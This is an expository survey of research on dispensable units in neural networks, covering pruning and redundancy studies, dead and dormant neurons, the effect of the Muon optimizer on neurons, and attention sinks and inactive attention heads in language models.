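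Larger deletions show the same pattern. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examines a layer of 512 units in another scene classifier. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts cut accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the 492 units least important for ski resorts instead reduced all-class accuracy to 2.1%. The network can therefore recognise ski resorts without most of the layer, but it needs those units to classify scenes in general.

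### Frivolous units

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied how the number of dispensable units changes with width. They trained networks at five widths, from a quarter to four times the standard number of units per layer. The networks included ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, and small networks on synthetic data. Inception-v3 was too large to widen throughout, so they widened only one of its layers beyond the standard width. Wider versions were at least as accurate as narrower ones.

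Casper and colleagues call a unit *frivolous* if a thinner network could compute nearly the same function without it, and they distinguish two kinds. *Prunable* units can be deleted without significantly changing the output. Finding the largest set of such units is NP-hard, so they deleted random sets and estimated how many units could be removed before 20% of the network's predicted labels on test images changed. They compared these labels with the intact network's predictions rather than the correct labels, because two networks can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. The 20% tolerance is loose, since a network that changes a fifth of its answers no longer computes quite the same function. The trends were similar at other tolerances, up to 50%.

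A unit is *redundant* if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer. Casper and colleagues counted these units using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. If 100 directions account for 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 units, 412 units count as redundant.

A redundant unit is not necessarily idle. Suppose $u_3=u_1+u_2$ on every input, and a unit in the next layer receives $u_3$ with a weight of 1. Deleting $u_3$ changes that unit's input, but adding 1 to each of its weights on $u_1$ and $u_2$ restores the input exactly. The network can compute the same function without a redundant unit, but in general only after someone adjusts the remaining weights.

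The *gain* $g$ is the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. Casper and colleagues argue that the expected gain is 2 in an untrained network with random weights, because the numbers of both kinds grow in proportion to the width. In the trained networks, $g$ exceeded 2 in every case except redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels.

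Most of the added units can be non-frivolous even when the gain is above 2. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 10 prunable ones, and $g=3$. The layer of 200 units then has 30 prunable units, so only 20 of the 100 added units are prunable. In every network that Casper and colleagues tested, the number of non-frivolous units also grew with width, though it usually less than doubled when the width doubled.

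The number of frivolous units also grew in networks that had memorised random labels, so this growth does not show that a network has learned a general rule. The ResNet56 exception, however, is consistent with the fragility that Morcos and colleagues found in memorising networks.

Explicit regularisation had only modest effects on these trends, whether through weight decay, dropout, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or all three. The weight decay result is less surprising than it may seem, because decay can create idle units as well as shrink their weights. The learning rate and batch size made no discernible difference. Initialisation had a larger effect. Among AlexNets that differed only in the variance of their starting weights, the schemes that produced more prunable units produced fewer redundant ones.

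Casper and colleagues tested whether frivolous units make a wide network harder to interpret. They generated images that strongly activate individual units and measured how much neighbouring pixels differed, treating smoother images as more interpretable. In ResNet18, the thin network's images were significantly smoother in the last of four blocks but not in the other three. In Inception-v3, the thin network's images were smoother in some layers and less smooth in others. Smoothness is a crude measure of interpretability, and they sampled only eight units per layer from each network, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

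### Removable without being repeated, and the reverse

Casper and colleagues show by construction that a network can have either kind of frivolous unit without the other. Take a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities $\mathbf u$ and outgoing weights $\theta$, so that its output is $\theta^T\mathbf u$. Double the layer in one of three ways:

| Activities | Outgoing weights | Extra prunable units? | Extra redundant units? |
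|---|---|---|---|
| $[\mathbf u,\mathbf u]$ | $[\theta,0]$ | Yes | Yes |
| $[\mathbf u,\mathbf v]$, with $\mathbf v$ unrelated to $\mathbf u$ | $[\theta,0]$ | Yes | No |
| $[\mathbf u,\mathbf u]$ | $\tfrac12[\theta+b,\ \theta-b]$, with $b$ large | No | Yes |

In the first two rows, half of the layer has outgoing weights of zero, so nothing reads it. In the third row the output is still correct, because

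$$\tfrac12(\theta+b)^T\mathbf u+\tfrac12(\theta-b)^T\mathbf u=\theta^T\mathbf u.$$

The $b$ terms cancel only when both copies are present. For a unit with $u=2$, $\theta=1$ and $b=100$, the copies have outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5. They contribute 101 and −99, which add up to the correct output of 2. Deleting the second copy changes the output to 101, and deleting the first changes it to −99. Deleting both gives 0, which is much closer to 2 than either of those outputs.

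This is the opposite of the max example, in which each unit was idle alone but the pair was essential. If $\theta$ were 0 here, removing both units would change nothing, although each would seem essential when tested alone. A search that deletes one unit at a time would therefore miss such an idle pair.

Weight decay works against such pairs. The output does not depend on $b$, so the loss does not affect $b$ as long as the two activities stay equal. The sum of the squared outgoing weights is $\frac12(\theta^2+b^2)$, which is smallest at $b=0$, so decay gradually shrinks $b$ until each copy has a weight of $\theta/2$. In the first row of the table, where $b=\theta$, decay brings the unread copy into use until both copies contribute equally. With $n$ equal copies, each supplies $1/n$ of the total, so deleting one has a small but nonzero effect.

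A wide network need not contain frivolous units. Casper and colleagues give the example of data in which the first number always equals the parity of the next $N$ binary digits (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones). One network can output the parity by reading the first number with a single unit. Another can compute it from the digits with $2^N$ units, one for each possible pattern. Both networks compute the same function on these data, and the second uses all of its units.

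### Copies that average out noise

In some wide networks, copies contribute roughly equally. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero, without retraining. In a network with 512 neurons in that layer, trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 random neurons were enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A linear map from those neurons could also reconstruct the activity of the whole layer almost perfectly, with small errors that were close to uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a *clone*.

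If clones are noisy copies of the same information, averaging them should reduce the network's error, just as the average of $n$ independent measurements has an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Doimo and colleagues found that, for subsets above the critical size, the gap between the test error and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank as one over the square root of the number of neurons kept. The network works nearly as well without the additional clones, but they do improve its accuracy a little.

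Clones appeared only when the network fitted its training data perfectly and was trained with weight decay. The same architecture trained on the same data without weight decay did not develop them. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet did not develop them either, even with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the usual number. It still misclassified about 8% of its training images.

Doimo and colleagues find that weight decay is needed, while *Frivolous Units* reports only a modest effect of regularisation. The difference may arise because Doimo and colleagues test whether random parts of one layer are interchangeable, while *Frivolous Units* counts units throughout the network under fixed tolerances. Width alone may make units linearly dependent. Weight decay may then help to make them interchangeable, partly by spreading the outgoing weights evenly, as in the calculation above.

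Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that random subsets of neurons also work well on tasks other than the one the network was trained on. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of neurons from the layer just before the output, and trained a new linear classifier on those neurons. For ResNet50, a classifier using 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. They call this *diffused redundancy*, because the useful information is spread across the layer and almost any sufficiently large subset contains enough of it.

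The share of neurons that are spare depends on the task and the layer's width. Nanda and colleagues could keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy after discarding 90% of ResNet50's neurons for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100 and only 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. When they trained a ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, a new classifier needed over 90% of them to come close to the full layer's performance. Dropout and a penalty on correlated neurons had almost no effect on the share that was spare.

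They trace the effect to the layer's low effective dimension. Subsets containing more than about 20% of the neurons supported roughly the same accuracy as an equal number of leading principal components. A random sample of neurons therefore captures most of the variation that any set of that size could.

The experiment is weaker evidence about idleness than simple deletion would be, because the new classifier can compensate for missing neurons by weighting the others differently. It detects redundant units better than prunable ones, as *Frivolous Units* defines those terms. When Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, as in the places classifier.

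### Inactive neurons in a layer of 4,096

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on synthetic data. The inputs came from 25 or 50 clusters, and the target depended on a different input direction in each cluster. Many neurons specialised, meaning that their incoming weights aligned with the directions relevant to a single cluster.

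They compared ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons. ReLU and GELU neurons apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum of the inputs, and GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons are gated, meaning that each computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other.

Abedsoltan and colleagues define *active* neurons by the size of their weights. An ordinary neuron's importance is $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$, the size of its outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. The active neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. An inactive neuron in this sense may still respond to every input, but its weights are very small.

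They then deleted all the inactive neurons and measured the error on new data. In a further step, they kept the surviving neurons' incoming weights fixed and refitted only the *readout*, which consists of the outgoing weights and the output bias. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over three training runs:

| Clusters | Neuron type | Active neurons | Full network | Active neurons only | Active only, readout refitted |
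|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ReLU | 3,879 | 0.0544 | 0.0851 | 0.0537 |
| 25 | GELU | 431 | 0.0235 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 |
| 25 | ReGLU | 406 | 0.0119 | 0.0119 | 0.0118 |
| 25 | SwiGLU | 249 | 0.0051 | 0.0052 | 0.0052 |
| 50 | ReLU | 3,332 | 0.0305 | 0.0305 | 0.0301 |
| 50 | GELU | 502 | 0.0268 | 0.0357 | 0.0299 |
| 50 | ReGLU | 399 | 0.0107 | 0.0107 | 0.0106 |
| 50 | SwiGLU | 692 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |

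The gated networks come closest to having a large set of units that do nothing. With 25 clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues deleted 94% of the SwiGLU neurons at once, and the error rose by about 2%. Copies within the deleted set cannot explain the small increase, because they were deleted too.

The ReLU network with 25 clusters lost only 217 neurons, about 5% of the layer, which together held at most 0.1% of the total importance. Its error still rose by 56%, so the deleted neurons had not been idle. Refitting the readout removed the whole increase, so the remaining neurons already carried enough information to replace them. Refitting also removed almost all of the increase in the GELU network with 25 clusters, but only about two-thirds of it in the one with 50.

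Most of the inactive gated neurons probably never grew from their very small initial weights. The SwiGLU network with 50 clusters trained without weight decay, so decay cannot have shrunk its 3,404 inactive neurons. These results don't show whether the same happens in language models, which use similar gated neurons but start from larger weights and train on far more varied data.

Abedsoltan and colleagues caution that the retained set of active neurons is approximately sufficient, but some of those neurons may be dispensable too.

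### What random deletion can detect

It is tempting to read robustness to random deletion as a count of idle units, but the two can come apart completely. Imagine a layer of 100 units in which 90 are idle and the other 10 are all essential. If we delete 20 units at random, the chance of missing all ten essential ones is

$$\frac{80}{100}\cdot\frac{79}{99}\cdots\frac{71}{91}\approx 0.095.$$

The layer fails about nine times out of ten, even though 90% of its units do nothing. If a layer instead has 100 equal copies of one unit, each supplying 1% of the output, deleting any 20 reduces the output by a fifth. In a classifier's last hidden layer, this often leaves the top answer unchanged, so the layer is robust even though none of its units are idle.

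Random deletion thus mainly detects how evenly a layer spreads its work. Robustness does show spare capacity, since the network can manage with fewer units. It does not show that any particular unit is idle, and fragility does not show that most units are in use. This affects the prunability measure in *Frivolous Units*, which averages over random sets and can miss a large removable set if the essential units are few. (Pruning methods that choose what to remove, including the search for "lottery tickets", small subnetworks with lucky starting weights, avoid this problem.)

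Zhou and colleagues compared random and deliberate deletion of units in the last convolutional layer of their places classifier. Deleting a random set made a negligible difference to accuracy on a given class. When they instead deleted ten units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class, accuracy on the class fell by more than 40 points on average.

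## Neurons that never activate

A ReLU neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to its layer's output, so it is idle on that input and no ablation is needed to show it. Finding such neurons only requires recording activations on a lot of text. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) did this for OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, legal documents, medical abstracts, mathematics problems and computer code, and called a neuron dead if its activation was zero on every token.

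In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. These layers were all in the first half of the network, and the second half had essentially no dead neurons. Larger models had more dead neurons. The layers with the most dead neurons were also the ones whose other neurons activated least often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have more neurons than they need. These layers mostly handle shallow patterns such as particular words, which are limited in number, whereas later layers handle a much larger range of meanings with the same number of neurons. This would explain where the dead neurons are but not how they became inactive, and the study looked only at fully trained models.

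### Dead neurons and rarely used ones

A neuron that does not activate on 20 million tokens may still activate on other text. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons they call dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

We can estimate how often a neuron could fire and still show no activation in a sample. If it fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently, the chance of seeing no activation in $N$ tokens is about $e^{-pN}$. This chance falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$, which for 20 million tokens is one token in about 6.7 million. A neuron just under that limit would fire about 15,000 times in a training run of 100 billion tokens. Real tokens are not independent, since a rare word tends to occur several times in one document and nowhere else, so a neuron could fire more often than this limit and still be missed.

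Some neurons in the same layers do activate, but only on inputs that a sample of text might not include. In the largest model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that each detect between one and five tokens. One of them responds to "weather" in its various spellings and to almost nothing else, so it would look dead on a sample that never mentioned the weather. Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, so an experimenter who skipped the opening tokens would miss them.

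A neuron's inactivity on a single input is much weaker evidence that it is idle than inactivity across many inputs. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the language model BLOOMZ-7B factual questions in ten languages and recorded which neurons were inactive at the last token in all ten versions of each question. Fewer than 10% of the inactive neurons stayed inactive across all the questions. When they checked every token of an input instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout. They conclude that engineers should be cautious about pruning neurons based on such a test.

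### Why gated neurons need a threshold

OPT dates from 2022, and most newer language models have replaced ReLU with gated neurons such as SwiGLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes

$$h=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

SiLU resembles ReLU but has no flat section. At $z=-10$, for example, it equals about −0.00045. The neuron's activation is exactly zero only if one of the two weighted sums is exactly zero, or if a value is too small for the computer to represent.

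Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained two gated models that differed only in their activation function. Each had 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons per MLP layer. An average of 911 neurons per layer were non-zero on a given token with ReLU in the gate, compared with all 5,632 with SiLU. The SiLU model therefore has no dead neurons by the criterion that Voita and colleagues used, even if some of its neurons have little or no effect on the output.

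Counting every value at or below zero as "off", as Wang and colleagues did for BLOOMZ, doesn't solve the problem, because the model uses GELU, whose small negative outputs can carry information. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), which studies neurons whose input distribution is far from a bell curve, reports that smooth activation functions leave much more structure below zero than ReLU does.

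So "dead" in a gated model has to mean "below some threshold", and choosing the threshold brings back the tolerance problem from the definition of idleness. A gated neuron with small weights also still gets a small gradient, whereas a dead ReLU neuron gets none. Near zero, SiLU$(z)$ is roughly $z/2$, so $h\approx\frac12(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$, and the gradient on each weight vector is proportional to the size of the other. If both vectors are a hundredth of their usual size, both gradients are about a hundredth of theirs. The neuron can therefore recover in principle, but whether it does depends on how the optimizer treats small gradients.

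### How Muon leaves some neurons behind

Adam scales each weight's step separately, which helps train weights with small gradients. The optimizer Muon, which developers of large language models have increasingly adopted since 2024, does not. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows that Muon can leave part of an MLP layer almost untrained.

Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. Let $M$ be the running average of the gradient for one matrix, and write it as $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, called singular values, give the strength of the gradient along separate directions. Muon sets them all to 1 and changes the weights by $-\eta\,UV^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights therefore move as far along a direction with a weak gradient as along one with a strong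 gradient.

This equalises directions but not neurons. The matrices that hold the $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$ vectors have one row per neuron, and usually several times as many rows as columns. The *leverage score* of row $i$ is

$$\ell_i=\|U_{i,:}\|^2,$$

the squared length of the $i$-th row of $U$. It is also the squared length of that row in Muon's update $UV^{\top}$, before the learning rate, because multiplying by $V^{\top}$ does not change lengths. The scores add up to $n$, so the average is $n/m$, but nothing forces them to be equal.

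If three neurons with two inputs each have gradients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.01,0)$, the rows of Muon's update are almost exactly these gradients. The third neuron has a leverage score of about 0.0001, compared with an average of $2/3$, and its weights move a hundredth as far as those of the other two. If these gradients persisted, Adam would move the third neuron's first weight as far as the first neuron's.

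Dewulf and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\ell_i\le\frac{\|M_{i,:}\|^2}{\sigma_n^2},$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the smallest singular value of $M$. A neuron with a small gradient gets a small update unless $\sigma_n$ is small too. The exception matters when a neuron's gradient points in a direction that no other neuron shares. If the three gradients were $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,0.01)$, the third neuron would have a leverage score of 1 and the first two would have 0.5 each.

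This can create a feedback loop in which a neuron with a small gradient gets a small update, continues to contribute little to the output, and so gets a small gradient at the next step. Weight decay probably makes this worse, because it shrinks the neuron's weights at the usual rate while the updates that would rebuild them are tiny.

When Dewulf and colleagues trained a 340-million-parameter model with Muon, the leverage scores split into two groups, one near the average and one near zero. The split formed early and then hardly changed. The pattern was much the same with squared ReLU activations, so the effect is not limited to gated neurons.

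This should not happen when a matrix has no more rows than columns and $M$ has full rank, because every row of $UV^{\top}$ then has length one and every neuron gets an update of the same size. Some models split most of their MLP layers into many small "experts", each with fewer neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. The neurons in these experts should therefore not die, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead ones in the experts they inspected.

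### Dead neurons in two released models

Dewulf and colleagues examined two released models that other developers had trained with Muon, to see whether the problem occurs outside their own experiments. Rnj-1 has 8.3 billion parameters and ordinary MLP layers throughout. Laguna-XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters, with an ordinary MLP in its first layer and experts in all the others.

They could not watch these models train, so they froze the weights, ran the models on text and accumulated the gradients that training would have used. A neuron counted as dead on a dataset if it met two conditions:

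- its leverage score was below 1% of the average in both the gate matrix and the up matrix
- its typical activation (the root mean square) was below 5% of the median for its layer.

They chose these cut-offs because those values picked out the dead neurons in their own training runs. The second condition is needed because a neuron that has finished learning something useful can also have a small gradient. Most neurons in Rnj-1 met both conditions or neither, but a noticeable share in the later layers had low leverage and large activations. A test based on gradients alone would have classified those neurons as dead.

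| Text | Rnj-1: dead neurons (of 524,288) | Laguna-XS.2, first layer: dead neurons (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| Other high-quality web text | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 5,627 | 2,338 |

About 1% of Rnj-1's neurons were dead. They were concentrated in the early layers, and in every layer after the tenth, fewer than 0.1% of neurons were dead. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 28.6% were dead.

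The counts barely change between kinds of text because nearly the same neurons are dead on each. In both models, more than 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. This is good evidence against the idea that these neurons specialise in a kind of text such as code and only look dead on prose. Some could still respond only to something missing from all four datasets, such as a rarely used language.

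Dewulf and colleagues measured these neurons but did not ablate them. The omission would hardly matter for OPT, because its dead neurons have activations of exactly zero. In the models Dewulf and colleagues studied, the activations are only small, and their effect also depends on the outgoing weights, which the criterion ignores. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is slight. If the 2,341 dead neurons in Laguna's first layer had outgoing weights like those of the other neurons, and their contributions were unrelated to one another, together they would supply at most about 3% of the size of the layer's output. That is probably an overestimate, since Dewulf and colleagues suspect that the outgoing weights are undertrained too. Still, nobody has shown that deleting these neurons leaves the models' predictions unchanged, and Dewulf and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

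### What happened when every neuron got an equal update

The training experiments are stronger evidence because Dewulf and colleagues changed the cause directly. Their variant of Muon, U-NorMuon, rescales the rows of the update to equal length, but only in matrices with more rows than columns. In the 340-million-parameter model, the dead neurons disappeared and the validation loss fell from 2.591 to 2.561.

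Both runs used the same architecture and data, so the optimizer caused the dead neurons. The network could have used them for the task.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the rescued neurons, because the new rule also changes the updates of all the other neurons. An unrelated refinement produced a gain about as large. Muon only approximates $UV^{\top}$ in practice, and replacing a crude approximation with a nearly exact calculation lowered the loss from 2.607 to 2.577 without equalising anything.

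Rescaling the rows leaves the columns of the update no longer perpendicular. Aurora, the optimizer that gives the paper its title, alternates between equalising the rows and making the columns perpendicular again until both conditions nearly hold. It prevented neuron death in all of Dewulf and colleagues' experiments. At 1.1 billion parameters, it averaged 57.2 on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for Muon. Its advantage in training loss also grew as the MLP layers were widened, as expected if Muon leaves more of a wider layer unused.

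U-NorMuon also eliminates dead neurons, but it averaged only 55.5 on those benchmarks, slightly below Muon, so eliminating them evidently doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026) makes a similar point in theory about NorMuon, an earlier optimizer that also balances the updates across neurons. It proves that in the worst case the number of steps NorMuon needs grows in proportion to the number of rows in the matrix, while Muon's guarantee has no such factor.

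### A penalty that silences neurons

Cetin and colleagues produced dead neurons as a side effect of trying to reduce the computation needed to run language models. They wanted most activations to be exactly zero so that the hardware could skip them. To achieve this, they used gated neurons with ReLU in the gate and added an *L1 penalty* (a small coefficient times the average absolute value of the activations) to the loss.

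Unlike weight decay, this penalty acts on a neuron only when the neuron is active. It pushes an activation of 0.01 towards zero as hard as an activation of 10, so the penalty is likely to outweigh the benefit of a neuron that helps only a little on the inputs that activate it. If the neuron's gate becomes negative on every input, the neuron is dead.

At the strength that Cetin and colleagues recommend, the average number of non-zero neurons per layer on a given token fell from 911 to 29. Over 30% of the neurons became permanently inactive, most of them within roughly the first thousand of 30,000 training steps. About 99.5% of neurons are inactive on an average token, but more than half of those are active on some other token.

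Cetin and colleagues also tested for permanent inactivity on fewer tokens than Voita and colleagues did for OPT. They counted a neuron as dead at a given step if it was zero on all of that step's tokens, just over a million. This test would usually count a neuron that fires once in five million tokens as dead, while the OPT test probably would not.

The penalised model did about as well as the ordinary one, with an average accuracy of 46.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4%, and a slightly higher loss (2.297, compared with 2.255). Cetin and colleagues then tried to revive the dead neurons. After every training step, they took each neuron whose gate was always negative, shrank its gate weights by 10% and added a little random noise. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Accuracy rose to 46.6%, a difference small enough to be chance, and the loss did not improve (2.298).

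Dead neurons are spare capacity, but they only hurt a model that would otherwise have used them. Under Muon, reviving them was associated with a lower loss. Under the L1 penalty, reviving them didn't change the loss, even though nearly a third of the neurons had been dead. This is probably because the penalty, rather than the number of working neurons, limits how much of the layer the model can use. The penalty also pushes the revived neurons toward inactivity, and an average of 29 neurons were still active on each token.

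### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

In the language models above, dead neurons appear early in training. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards by trial and error, they accumulate. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. They scored each neuron by its average activity divided by the average for its layer,

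$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb E_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb E_x|h_k(x)|},$$

where $H$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and called a neuron *$\tau$-dormant* if $s_i\le\tau$. With ReLU and $\tau=0$, this means dead on the inputs tested. The percentage of such neurons rose steadily throughout training.

In these agents, neurons appear to go dormant mainly because the training targets keep changing. The agents learn to predict future rewards, and they compute their targets partly from their own earlier predictions, which change as they learn. Sokar and colleagues reproduced the effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but when they reshuffled the labels at intervals, the number jumped at each reshuffle. They also trained a game-playing network on a fixed set of recorded games. The number of dormant neurons fell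 with fixed random targets and rose with the usual changing targets. The recorded games never changed, so new kinds of input are not the main cause.

Unlike Dewulf and colleagues, they also removed the neurons. They permanently pruned each dormant neuron they found during training, and the agent performed as well as before. Removing a neuron that is always zero has no immediate effect, but the agent was no worse off later either, so the pruned neurons would not have come back into use.

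The agents did better, though, when Sokar and colleagues recycled dormant neurons instead of removing them. Their method, ReDo, gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The neuron then activates without affecting the network's output, but gradient descent can readily change that. ReDo helped most when the agents made many updates for each new piece of experience, which otherwise increased dormancy and hurt performance. Recycling random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse.

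Sokar and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the width of the layers left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dormancy rises late in the training of large networks, along with a loss of learning ability. It also finds that using sparse networks, in which many of the individual weights are missing, prevents this loss.

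Later researchers question whether low activity is the right thing to measure. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined newer agents, whose networks have residual connections, layers that rescale activations, and sometimes activation functions other than ReLU. In an agent controlling a simulated walking dog, ReDo reset many neurons that were still receiving large gradients and missed many that were not. Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to the size of each neuron's gradient instead of its activation. Resetting neurons by this score worked as well as ReDo in simple networks and better in the newer ones. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that relay emergency communications, also uses gradients but combines them with activity, on the grounds that a neuron with low activity and a large gradient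 may be becoming useful.

The gradient score identifies neurons that have stopped learning, while ablation tests whether the network depends on a neuron. A neuron can stop learning while the network still depends on it, which may be the case for the low-leverage, high-activation neurons in Rnj-1's later layers.

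## Attention heads that add almost nothing

Unlike a ReLU neuron, an attention head has no function that can set its output to exactly zero. For each token $i$, it outputs a weighted average of *value vectors*, one for every token up to and including $i$:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the head's score for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$. The formula for the weights $A_{ij}$, called *softmax*, makes them positive and sum to one, so they cannot all be zero. The head can still output almost nothing if it gives nearly all of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero.

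Suppose a head's attention score is 5 for the first token and 0 for each of three later tokens. After the softmax, the first token gets 98% of the weight, because $e^5\approx148$ and $e^0=1$. If its value vector has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, the head's output has length at most about 0.07.

An *attention sink* is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens despite having little relevance to them. In language models it is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to.

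### Why a head learns to use a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a softmax head to use a sink. The proof uses a task in which each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the opening marker, and at every other position it must output zero. A single attention layer that does this accurately enough must put nearly all of its attention on the opening marker at every position except the trigger.

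The proof works by contradiction. If the layer put substantial weight on ordinary tokens while outputting zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero. But then the layer could not output the correct average at the trigger, which depends on those tokens. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where only one layer has to use a sink, and only at some position. Ran-Milo also shows that a layer with ReLU in place of softmax can solve the task without a sink, because its attention weights can all be zero.

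In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues examined how attention sinks form during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters in which each character usually depended only on the one before it. But after any of three trigger characters, the model had to copy the character that preceded the trigger. The MLP layer learned the usual transitions, and the attention head learned the copying. When they set the head's output to zero, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions did not get worse.

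On non-trigger tokens, anything the head adds makes a good prediction worse. Gradient descent therefore moves the head's attention to the first token, whose value vector worsens it least. As that token gets more attention, its value vector affects the predictions more, so training shrinks the vector. The smaller vector makes the token an even better place for unneeded attention. Guo and colleagues saw the same sequence when they ran saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B on a short test prompt. In layer 24, attention to the first token and the full stop quickly rose above 90%, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

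A dead ReLU neuron stays idle because it gets no gradient. In these heads, the loss gradient itself produces the idleness.

### Counting inactive heads in 14 models

Researchers knew that many heads were removable before they knew about attention sinks. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a translation score that runs from 0 to 100. The heads pruned last had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found they could remove most heads one at a time without a significant loss in performance, and could cut many layers to a single head. But when they removed heads from the whole network together, they had to keep most of them. Some of the individually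 removable heads must therefore have had functions that other heads could take over.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, asked how many heads do nothing on a given input. They tested 14 models from the Llama-3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They scored every head in six ways:

- its average attention to the first token
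- how concentrated its attention is on a few tokens
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all the value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens.

Each score also had a version divided by the average for the head's layer, making 12 scores in all. On every forward pass (one run of the model on one input), the researchers computed a score for each head and set the head's output to zero if the score crossed a threshold, so the removed heads could differ from one question to the next. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's.

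| Model | Removable, by first-token attention | Removable, by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13% | 5.76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

On average, more than 12% of the heads could be removed. They were removed together, so duplication among them cannot explain the result. The averages were higher on two other multiple-choice tests, at 21.38% for PIQA (physical common sense) and 14.45% for WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

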